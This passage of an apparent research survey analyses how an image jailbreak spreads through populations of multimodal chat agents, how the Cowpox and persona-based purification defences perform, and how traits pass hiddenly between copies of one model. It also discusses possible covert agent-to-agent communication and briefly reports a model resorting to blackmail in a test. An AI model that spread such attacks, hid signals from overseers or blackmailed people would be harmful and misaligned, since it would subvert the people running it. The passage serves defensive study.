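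Part of the failure was also due to how the researchers counted outputs. Many agents counted as symptom-free had written something very close to the harmful sentence. One replaced an insult with another, one added a request to name the colour of the sky, and one ended with a placeholder in place of its own name. The researchers recounted the three runs with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, and accepted any output that scored above 0.5. By round 31, the average scores were 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63. They conclude that their main results understate the spread.

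This complicates the model's assumption that carrying the picture and showing symptoms are independent. An agent has to retrieve the picture before it can pass it on or respond to it, so failed retrieval lowers both rates. Symptoms may also affect later retrieval. Wu and colleagues argue that harmful text in an agent's history makes the agent more likely to select the altered picture again.

### One agent or 1,024

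The full title of *Agent Smith* is *A Single Image Can Jailbreak One Million Multimodal LLM Agents Exponentially Fast*. In the caption to its first figure, an attacker puts the image into the memory of one randomly selected agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* repeats the claim that one infected agent led to over a million, and credits it to other researchers.

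The million-agent run used a single image, which was in the albums of 1,024 agents at the start. Gu and colleagues explain in the body of the paper that they started with that many agents to save computation. The runs they report that started from one agent had populations of 256 and 1,024.

If the simulation started with one carrier instead of 1,024, it would take about 17 rounds to reach 1,024 carriers, assuming growth by a factor of 1.5 per round. Growth would still be exponential, but nearly all of the million agents would be infected after about 44 to 48 rounds, not the reported 27 to 31.

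An outbreak that starts from a single carrier can also die out by chance, which the equation leaves out because it describes averages. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, this would happen in about one outbreak in six, because the first few carriers might all lose the picture before passing it on. Albums of ten make this much less likely. If CLIP always chose the altered picture, the first carrier would have to be the answerer ten times in a row to lose it without passing it on, a chance of about one in a thousand. An outbreak from one agent would therefore very probably have succeeded in the million-agent population too, but this is a prediction from the smaller runs. The million-agent simulation started with 1,024 carriers, so chance had almost no effect.

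### Two backbones in one population

Wu et al. and Ma et al. both cite *Agent Smith* for the claim that a shared backbone makes a population of agents more vulnerable. This is reasonable to expect, since the agents all have the same gaps in their refusals, but *Agent Smith* does not test it experimentally.

The closest test of whether mixing backbones offers protection is a run with 256 agents, half using LLaVA-1.5 7B and half using InstructBLIP 7B. By the end, almost all the agents of both kinds were infected. The researchers had prepared the picture for both models, so the run shows that one picture can be made to work on two models at once, but not how a picture made for one model would affect the other.

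The two halves also had backbones built on the same family of language models, Vicuna, and all the agents used the same CLIP model to search their albums. CLIP determines which picture an agent passes on, so the two halves hardly differed in how they spread pictures.

A fair test would prepare the picture for one backbone and release it in a mixed population. The equation suggests two quite different outcomes. Suppose first that half the agents can neither respond to the picture nor pass it on. Only the other half can become carriers, and the balance of gains and losses becomes

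β*c*(½ − *c*)/2 = γ*c*, which gives *c* = ½ − 2γ/β.

If half the agents are immune, the share of carriers falls from 75% to 25% when β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. This also protects many of the other agents, because half of a carrier's chats are with partners that can't be infected. The threshold for spread doubles from β = 2γ to β = 4γ.

If the second backbone instead ignores the harmful content but its agents still retrieve the picture and pass it on, like the carriers in the failed runs, the share of carriers stays at 75%. The number of agents with symptoms halves, but the symptom-free agents keep passing the picture to the others. This second outcome seems more likely than the first because all the agents use the same CLIP model to retrieve pictures. A designer who wants diversity to slow an outbreak would therefore have to vary the retrieval model as well as the backbone.

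Some later evidence suggests that the mix of models matters, though it concerns a different kind of spread. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared populations built on one model family with a mixed one and found that the composition changed how false claims spread before any defence was in place. Each agent had to accept and repeat those claims as text, so the backbone model influenced every step, whereas it had almost no influence on the spread in Gu and colleagues' population.

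## Two methods for clearing an infected chat population

An outbreak in the simulated chat population dies out if the transmission rate is at most twice the recovery rate, but Gu and colleagues left open how to achieve this. Two later groups built defences for the same simulation. In *Cowpox*, Wu and colleagues add a few guardian agents that release a harmless picture, which displaces the harmful one. In Foresight-Guided Local Purification, published in May 2026, Ma and colleagues have every agent check its album and delete the harmful picture. A warning in the agents' instructions would not stop the spread, because the software copies the picture whatever an agent writes about it.

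### A harmless picture that retrieval prefers

Wu and colleagues assume that a defender controls only a few agents, since the rest may run on other people's phones or vehicles. Most of their tests used 128 agents, including four guardians.

A guardian chats like any other agent, but a language model also inspects its answers. If an answer looks harmful, the guardian replaces the picture that led to it in its own album with a "cure", a harmless picture altered so that CLIP ranks it slightly above the harmful one when an agent's recent conversation contains the harmful text. The cure then spreads from album to album as the harmful picture did. Like the seed agents that spread cooperation, a small minority of guardians changes how the rest behave, but without having to persuade them.

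The guardian can build the cure from the harmful picture or from a clean picture it has stored. Building it from the harmful picture can restore what that picture originally showed. In a test with 200 pictures, answers about the cures shared most of their wording with answers about the originals (BLEU scores of 0.82 to 0.87), while answers about the harmful versions shared almost none.

Wu and colleagues follow one agent through this process. Mary, a peppy mouse whose hobby is fashion, received the harmful picture from Ronnie in round 3 and passed it on in round 4. In round 25, Leanna showed Mary the cure. In round 26, when Mary next asked a question, CLIP ranked the cure slightly above the harmful picture, so Mary passed on the cure instead.

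The harmful picture was still in Mary's album at that point, so a cured agent can remain a carrier. Ma and colleagues call this superficial suppression. However, albums drop their oldest pictures first, so a harmful picture that arrived before the cure will normally be dropped before it.

### Why the cure must outpace reinfection

Wu and colleagues model three states: clean, infected and cured. Here "infected" means that the harmful picture is the one an agent passes on, and "cured" means that the cure is. Four rates describe what can happen when one agent questions another:

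- **β:** the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer.
- **δ:** the chance that a cured questioner gives the cure to a clean answerer.
- **ε:** the chance that a cured questioner cures an infected answerer.
- **η:** the chance that an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer.

If *x* is the share of infected agents and *y* the share of cured ones, the shares in the next round are

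*x*(*t*+1) = *x* + ½[β*x*(1 − *x* − *y*) + η*xy* − ε*xy*],

*y*(*t*+1) = *y* + ½[δ*y*(1 − *x* − *y*) + ε*xy* − η*xy*].

A cured agent questions an infected one as often as the reverse happens, so the contest between the two pictures depends on whether ε is larger than η. If it is, and at least one agent has the cure, the whole population eventually becomes cured. The proof assumes that agents never forget a picture and that δ equals ε. The increase in *y* then simplifies to

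½*y*[ε(1 − *y*) − η*x*].

No cured agent is infected, so *x* cannot exceed 1 − *y*. When ε is larger than η, the bracket therefore stays positive until *y* reaches 1.

The condition guarantees how the outbreak ends, but because it does not involve β, it does not limit how far the infection spreads first. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents are infected, 100 are cured and 300 are clean, with β, δ and ε all 0.8 and η 0.2. In the next 500 chats, we should expect 72 clean agents to become infected and 12 to receive the cure. We should also expect 24 infected agents to be cured and 6 cured agents to become infected again. The cured group grows by 30, or 30%, but the infected group still grows by 54.

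### What four guardians achieved

The table shows one of the settings Wu and colleagues tested, with cures built from the harmful picture. Values are percentages of the 128 agents.

| | No defence | Four guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at round 16 | 60.94 | 28.13 |
| Infected at round 32 | 85.94 | 55.46 |
| Infected at round 50 | 93.75 | 3.13 |
| Highest level reached | 99.21 | 74.22 |
| Ever infected by round 32 | 100 | 90.63 |

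Results were similar across four versions of the harmful picture and both ways of making the cure. Infection peaked at between 55% and 78% and had fallen to 3.13% or less by round 50. Cowpox therefore ends an outbreak without preventing most of the infections. That might be acceptable if infected agents only write offensive sentences in a chat, but much less so if each one sends a command to a tool, since a single command may do damage.

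The peak is high partly because the guardians start late. A guardian cannot make a cure until another agent shows it the harmful picture. Each guardian answers in half the rounds, so if a share *c* of agents carry the picture and always pass it on, four guardians together receive it 2*c* times per round on average. While *c* grows by a factor of 1.5 per round early on, the expected total over all rounds so far is about 6*c*. The first sighting should come when roughly a sixth of the population, about 21 agents, already carries the picture, and the cure then starts from a single album.

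More guardians should find the picture sooner, and the results are consistent with this. With 16 guardians, the peak fell to about 40%. When the population grew to 512 but the number of guardians stayed at four, the peak came later and was higher.

A longer text history also lowered the peak, because the cure outranks the harmful picture only while harmful text remains in an agent's recent conversation. Agents with smaller albums lose both the cure and the harmful picture sooner. According to Wu and colleagues, this lowers the peak but means more agents get infected at some point, because those that lose the cure can catch the harmful picture again.

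Wu and colleagues also tested a mixed population, in which each agent was randomly given one of two backbones and one of two retrieval models. The harmful picture was less effective than in a uniform population, and Cowpox worked almost as well as it had there. This supports varying the retrieval model along with the backbone, although the test can't show which mattered because it changed both at once.

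### A weak detector and a second attack

The inspector was LLaVA-1.5, the same small model that ran the agents, and it answered only yes or no. It correctly classified 84.7% of a mixture of harmful sentences and ordinary chat. Wu and colleagues give a false negative rate of 12.5% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. These rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so the rates are probably shares of all the items tested. In that case, if half the items were harmful, the inspector missed a quarter of the harmful ones.

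This was good enough because guardians usually see the harmful picture many times during an outbreak. If each check missed a quarter of harmful pictures, only about 1.6% would escape three independent checks, so a miss mostly delays the cure. False alarms also do little damage, because only four agents can raise them and the result is another harmless picture. But the harmful sentences were also easy to recognize. In one published example, two agents looking at a picture of people on a dirt road both called for mass murder. An inspector this weak might never flag a plausible false claim, even after many checks.

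Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. In round 65, after the cure had spread, the attacker turned a copy of it into a new harmful picture that retrieval would rank even higher. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first, which the researchers attribute to partial immunity.

They argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because a harmful picture must be retrieved ahead of other pictures and trigger the harmful output, while a cure only has to be retrieved. This leaves out that the cure must also be harmless. In their tests, cures built from harmful pictures usually lost the harmful effect on their own, but this is not guaranteed. The attacker in these tests released only one new picture and did not try to get past the inspector.

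### Checking one agent under several personas

Ma and colleagues use personas to detect infection. Before an agent chats with anyone, it simulates conversations with itself, and nothing from them reaches another agent. It plays several personas drawn from a pool, each with its own name, gender and personality. In each pair, one persona writes a plan, retrieves a picture from the agent's real album and asks a question, and the other answers.

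In a clean agent, different personas write different plans and tend to retrieve different pictures. In an infected agent the plans still differ, but most of them retrieve the harmful picture. Retrieval entropy measures this difference. If *p*(*I*) is the share of persona pairs that retrieve picture *I*, the entropy is

*E* = −Σ *p*(*I*) log₂ *p*(*I*),

where the sum runs over every picture that at least one pair retrieved. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, and base 2 gives bits.

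For example, eight personas form four pairs. In a clean agent, two pairs might retrieve the picture of the grand piano, one the claw-foot tub and one the hanging terrarium. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Four different pictures would give 2 bits. If the agent is infected and all four pairs retrieve the harmful picture, that picture's share is 1 and the entropy is 0.

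Clean personas can choose the same picture by chance, so the software also measures how similar the simulated conversations are in meaning. It flags the agent only if both the pictures and the conversations vary too little. The cut-offs come from clean populations.

Ma and colleagues varied the number of personas in a test with 800 agents:

| Personas | Infected agents flagged (%) | Clean agents flagged (%) | Relative time |
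|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.42 | 26.42 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 90.83 | 7.32 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 99.17 | 5.54 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 99.58 | 5.54 | 4.0 |

With one or two personas, the check was no better than chance, flagging clean agents about as often as infected ones. Two personas form only one pair, and the check needs at least two pairs to compare. The researchers chose four personas as their default to save time, although six or eight were more accurate.

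### Rollback and the halving search

Once the software flags an agent, it still has to find the harmful picture. It first estimates whether the infection is new by averaging the meaning of the simulated conversations and comparing the result with the previous round's:

drift = 1 − cos(current average, previous average).

A harmful picture that has just arrived changes the agent's output, so the drift is large. In that case the picture is probably the newest in the album, and the software rolls the agent back by deleting its latest picture and conversation.

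If the drift is small, the harmful picture may have been in the album for some time and could be anywhere in it, so the software runs a halving search. It splits an album of ten into two groups of five and repeats the persona check on each. It keeps any group that passes and splits any that fails into groups of two and three. The search stops at groups of three or fewer, so the software checks these and deletes any that fail. With one harmful picture and no errors, this takes four checks after the first and also deletes one or two clean pictures.

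Ma and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 agents, of which 40% had one harmful picture, 40% had two and 20% had none. The method removed 97.7% of the harmful pictures and kept 80.6% of the clean ones. Deleting the newer half of the album removed only 51.7% of the harmful pictures. The method's design causes some of the loss of clean pictures, but small groups are probably also harder to judge, since personas choosing from two or three pictures will often pick the same one.

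### Results, false alarms and cost

In populations of 128 agents with four infected at the start, the defence cut the share ever infected from over 95% to at most 5.47% (seven agents). In most settings the share was zero, because the agents deleted the harmful picture before the first chat. When a quarter of the population started infected, infections rose briefly and the defence cleared them within two or three rounds.

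Ma and colleagues also ran Cowpox under their own conditions. The table gives the highest percentage of agents infected at one time for one version of the harmful picture. It leaves out InstructBLIP because of the duplicated results.

| Backbone | No defence | Cowpox | Local purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100 | 40.6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 92.2 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.6 | 82.8 | 0 |

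On the last two backbones, every agent in the Cowpox runs was infected at some point. Cowpox generally did worse here than in its own paper, perhaps because these outbreaks were faster. Without a defence, 85% of agents had been infected by round 11, compared with round 21 in a similar setting in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the guardians had less time. The two methods also differ in the access they require. Local purification needs access to the album and history of every agent it protects, so a defender who controls only four of 128 agents could not use it to protect the others.

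In tests with eight versions of the harmful picture, the persona check wrongly flagged between 5.7% and 7.1% of clean agents. About 86% of flagged agents were infected, but that share depends on how common infection is. (Ma and colleagues state that 70% of the agents in these tests carried the picture, but their rates are consistent only if about 30% did.) With four infected agents among 128, roughly two-thirds of those flagged would be clean. If the software checks every round, a clean agent would be wrongly flagged about four times in 64 rounds on average, and may lose clean pictures each time. This loss hardly matters when the pictures show interchangeable furniture, but it would if they were records the agent needed.

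The defence takes more computation than the factor of 2.0 for four personas suggests, because that factor is relative to a simulation with one persona, not to a population without a defence. With four personas, each agent simulates at least two chats before each real one. A population of 128 would then run 256 simulated chats for every 64 real ones, about five times as many chats in total as without the defence, not counting album searches. Ma and colleagues suggest running the simulations while agents are idle, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

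### What a shared cure does to variety

Ma and colleagues' main objection to Cowpox is that it replaces one picture shared by the whole population with another. This follows from Wu and colleagues' proof, in which success means that every agent passes on the cure. Wu and colleagues observed that guardians tend to choose only one or two cures, and warn that this may make conversations monotonous. They suggest switching off the guardians' retrieval for a time and having them release cures based on different pictures. They also acknowledge that a cure cannot fully restore lost information.

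Ma and colleagues measured the loss by adding up retrieval entropy over 64 rounds and comparing the total with that of a clean population. On LLaVA-1.5, undefended populations kept 27% to 29% of the clean total, Cowpox populations kept 41% to 60%, and populations with local purification kept all of it. On InternVL2, local purification kept 54% and Cowpox kept 18%, a smaller gap than on LLaVA-1.5.

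The evidence that Cowpox makes the conversations themselves alike is weaker. On LLaVA-1.5, the average difference in meaning between conversations in the same round was 0.51 in the clean population, 0.47 to 0.58 with Cowpox, and 0.27 or less in undefended outbreaks. Conversations moved further from the clean population's usual subjects with Cowpox than with local purification, but they were about as varied. The loss of variety was therefore mainly in which pictures the agents chose.

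Variety among agents is useful when they are supposed to check one another's work. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) points out that several agents can look like several safeguards but act as one. A defence that removes the harmful content but leaves every agent attending to the same item could still weaken these checks.

### Variety as a sign of health

Local purification assumes that a clean agent's output varies with its persona, but this may not always be true. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas. On Qwen3-4B, every persona gave the same answer to 17 of 131 moral questions. Adding more personas did not make personality-test answers as varied as real people's. Agents with a narrow job might vary as little. If every persona has to ask about the same invoice, a clean agent could look infected.

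Clean conversations can also become less varied over time. In Ma and colleagues' clean population on LLaVA-1.5, the measure of how much conversations differ fell from 0.65 in round 4 to 0.38 in round 64. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran groups of three agents for up to 1,000 rounds on models including Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but their messages stayed close in meaning to the early ones, and none of 13 remedies, including different persona prompts, reliably widened the range of meanings. Those agents exchanged only text, so the results may not apply to how agents choose pictures. Still, Ma and colleagues stopped at 64 rounds, and cut-offs set in short, clean runs could cause more false alarms in longer ones.

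### One simulation and one kind of attack

Both groups built their defences for one simulation, in which agents chat in random pairs, keep small albums and retrieve images from them with CLIP. They tested the defences only on small, old models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Cowpox would have to be modified for systems with other procedures, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explored agents that exchange only text.

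Other groups have developed defences for teams of agents that exchange text. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the effect of a message before it spreads, but it uses a small neural network, trained on normal traffic, instead of personas. It blocks or regenerates a suspicious message and leaves the agent in place. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original attackers and corrects the replies of the agents they have converted. When the researchers dealt only with the attackers, the converted agents went on spreading the harmful content. The paper does not compare INFA-Guard with Cowpox.

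The two picture defences also rely on how this particular attack behaves. Cowpox needs output that its inspector can recognize as harmful, and local purification needs a picture that is retrieved nearly every time. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily avoid detection, because a harmful picture needs repetitive behaviour to work reliably. They did not test this, and the mathematics of the outbreak gives some reason to doubt it. If the harmful picture were retrieved only 30% of the time, two persona pairs would both retrieve it in 9% of checks. With an album of ten pictures, a carrier would then pass it on about 1.3 times on average before the defence caught it or newer pictures pushed it out. Because that average is above one, the outbreak could still grow, though more slowly. Using more personas would not obviously help, since all the pairs would be less likely to retrieve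 the same picture.

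## Shared errors and unnoticed influence between copies of one model

After a defence has cleared the harmful item from every agent's album, the agents still have the same weights. Although their personas differ, they may make the same mistakes and react in the same way to details that nobody meant as a signal. Most research on shared mistakes compares different models, so it is only indirect evidence about copies of one model.

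### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

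Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Shared errors can easily exceed the rate expected from random guessing, though, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two accurate models would then agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong.

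Two copies of one model would always agree if they read the same text and chose words without randomness. Personas and random sampling reduce this agreement, but Kim and colleagues did not measure by how much. All 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 moral questions, which suggests that the reduction may be very small on some items.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This problem is likely to be worse when an agent reviews the work of another agent built on the same model.

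### Ten reviewers or ten copies

Suppose ten agents look for faults in a program, and each misses 20% of them. Let *p* = 0.2 be the chance that one agent misses a given fault. Let ρ be the chance that all ten behave as one on that fault, so that either all of them find it or none does. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The chance that nobody finds the fault is

ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*¹⁰.

| ρ | Faults missed by all ten, per 1,000 | Independent reviewers needed for the same result |
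|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 |

Even at ρ = 0.1, ten agents do little better than two independent ones. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. If two exact copies both judge the program sound, the second judgement adds no evidence to the first.

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It doesn't estimate ρ, which depends on how often they err on the same question. Comparing the accuracy of personas, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't give ρ either, because two personas that each miss 20% of questions may miss the same ones or different ones.

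### Similar answers to open questions

When a task has no single right answer, agents may all propose the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so using several models added less variety than one might expect.

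These scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but note that this only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but nobody has compared it with the similarity between answers written by people.

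Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers were very similar in some cases. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which is encouraging for anyone relying on personas, but Kong and colleagues found that different persona prompts did not reliably widen the range of meanings in long conversations.

### A trait that passes through unrelated data

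A shared backbone may also let one model influence another through text that seems to have nothing to do with the influence. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the best-known case in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
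2. The researchers discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares two student models trained on the same 25,800 lists. One learned through a very small add-on to its weights (a method called LoRA) and said "cat" 87% of the time. Training changed all the weights of the other, which said "cat" only 3% of the time.

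Nief and colleagues concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues dispute this. In their experiments, students that had barely picked up the preference acquired it strongly when given enough data, or when training penalised large changes to the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that anything pushing training towards a simple solution also favours the hidden preference.

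Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. A new persona prompt might therefore hide an acquired trait without removing it. The prompts in these tests were mostly one or two lines, such as "You are ChatGPT", so it is unclear whether a full character would have this effect.

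### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for why a shared starting point helps. In simplified form, it runs as follows.

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. Training then gives the teacher a trait by shifting its weights by a small amount Δ.
2. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each weight affects the output.
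3. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step.
4. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction on any input to which the two respond differently. If the teacher's shift was a small step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too.

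As an example, a teacher model has two weights, which shift by (1, 2), and a student starts from the teacher's original weights. On an unrelated input, the output changes by 0.5 per unit of the first weight and 0.1 per unit of the second. The two models' outputs then differ by 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. With η = 1, the student's weights change by 0.7 × (0.5, 0.1) = (0.35, 0.07), and the overlap with the teacher's shift is 0.35 × 1 + 0.07 × 2 = 0.49. If the student had a different starting point, its first weight might affect the output quite differently from the teacher's, so the overlap could just as well be negative.

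The guarantee covers only one small step from the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full course of training, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match three extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a similar digit task and found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the shared start.

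The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher was given only a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a fixed push on the model's activations, which the student learns to reproduce. The push taken from one version of OLMo-3-7B helped explain number lists from a sibling version, but pushes did not carry over between model families.

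### Students built on a different model

Early results suggested that subliminal learning fails when teacher and student have different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it becomes much weaker but does not always disappear. They trained many students on number lists and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every student in a control group. The results for small Pythia models were as follows:

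| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

Here the starting weights are a model's random weights before any training. The preference also passed weakly between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Much of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's language ability, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

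Sharing a model no longer gave a consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The influence is less hidden with this method, however, because the probabilities include those for animal names. Removing these names sharply reduced the transfer.

Skills can also pass between copies of a model through answers to unrelated requests. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher that had become very good at counting letters answered 11,000 such requests. A student built on the same model and trained on those answers gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting, and 32.5 in a variant of the training. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. These results come from one pair of models, and skills may not spread the way preferences do.

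Something similar may happen in ordinary development. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that sometimes confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both behaviours largely to the model that had written its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they consider.

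All of this requires training, so it doesn't happen when agents only talk to each other. But if a developer trains the backbone on transcripts from its own agents, a trait that one persona prompt produced could end up in the weights, and so in every agent.

### Hidden influence in a conversation

Agents can also influence one another in this indirect way without any training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of six agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed the first agent to favour a certain number and to spread that preference. They had chosen the number because favouring it also made this model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and the researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations (under 1%) that mentioned the animal.

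(The agents did discuss the number openly. Only its link to the animal was hidden, unlike in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where agents openly argue for an idea.)

Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after talking about the chosen numbers, averaged over ten numbers per animal.

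| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Much of the effect was gone by the second agent for most animals. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested. Sending replies back along the chain made no significant difference, and tests on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

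A large multiple can also correspond to a very small rate. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model with no prior conversation. Because no rate can exceed 100%, that model named the lion in at most 0.07% of its answers. The sixth agent's 9.4-fold increase therefore brings the rate to less than 0.7%.

Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for harm, using a chain of three agents and 684 questions about common misconceptions. Without a conversation, the model answered 78.7% correctly, and with openly harmful instructions 63.4%. The researchers then compared numbers associated with low accuracy and numbers associated with high accuracy:

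| Numbers discussed | Agent 1 (%) | Agent 2 (%) | Agent 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with low accuracy | 70.8 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Associated with high accuracy | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 |

The third agent's accuracy differed by 0.4 percentage points, or about three questions, between the two sets of numbers. With either set, accuracy was more than four points below the starting level, so most of the loss came from the conversation itself. The difference between the sets is statistically significant but is weak evidence of a practical danger.

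The comparison with a virus is also loose. The number spreads only if each agent writes it out again, whereas software copied the picture exactly in the album simulation. Only the first agent is instructed to promote the number, and Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that later agents may fail to pass on the preference.

### Many weak cues at once

A single number is a weak cue, but weak cues can add up. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant text in front of a question and varied its details, such as which animals a list contained or how a story phrased each sentence. The effects were close to additive:

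log-odds of an answer ≈ *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ,

where *b* is the model's starting tendency and each *c* is the effect of one detail. Odds are the chance of an answer divided by the chance of the alternative, so adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. Suppose a model says "yes" 6% of the time and each detail doubles the odds. One detail raises this only to about 11%, but ten raise it to over 98%.

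In one published case, Qwen3-8B answered "no" to a moral question 94% of the time after reading a short story about a walk. When every sentence of the story was reworded but the meaning kept, it answered "yes" 99.9% of the time. Models that reason before answering were also susceptible. Claude Sonnet 5 either never or always said that it was conscious, depending on a list of animals, and GPT-5.6-terra answered "yes" to the moral question between 31% and 87% of the time, depending on typing errors. To limit costs, the researchers concentrated on questions where these models' answers already varied noticeably, so the results don't show that every answer is this easy to change.

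Agents that run on one model are at risk when they all read the same document, because details that push one agent towards an answer will tend to push the others the same way. Their agreement will then look like confirmation. Different personas might reduce this risk by giving each agent a different starting tendency *b*. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the relative effects of details could persist when they reworded the surrounding prompt, so the same details may still push agents with different personas in the same direction.

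### Identical weights, related weights and missing tests

Most of these effects can occur between models with different weights. Models from different companies share errors, and number lists can carry a faint preference between unrelated models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that text chosen for its effect on one model usually pushed other models in the same direction, most reliably within a model family, though often not far enough to change their answers. Only the theoretical guarantee for subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and even in that case the teacher's weights have already moved away from the student's.

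The link between a number and an animal may be more model-specific. Weckbecker and colleagues expect it to differ between models, but all the agents in each of their chains ran on the same model. The mixed-backbone run in *Agent Smith* doesn't resolve this, because its picture was made to work on both models.

A useful test would put an agent built on a different model in the middle of the chain. If that agent repeated the number without its own favourite animal changing, the next agent on the original model might still be affected. The middle agent would then be acting like the symptom-free carriers in the picture simulation.

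It is also unknown whether agents can pass on combinations of weak cues. Boix-Adsera and Tessler warn that agents might use them to communicate covertly, but in their experiments the researchers wrote the text and a single model read it. An agent that summarizes a message in its own words would probably remove many cues that depend on spelling or phrasing, though cues that depend on content, such as which animals a list includes, are more likely to survive.

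## A belief that spreads through a team of coding agents

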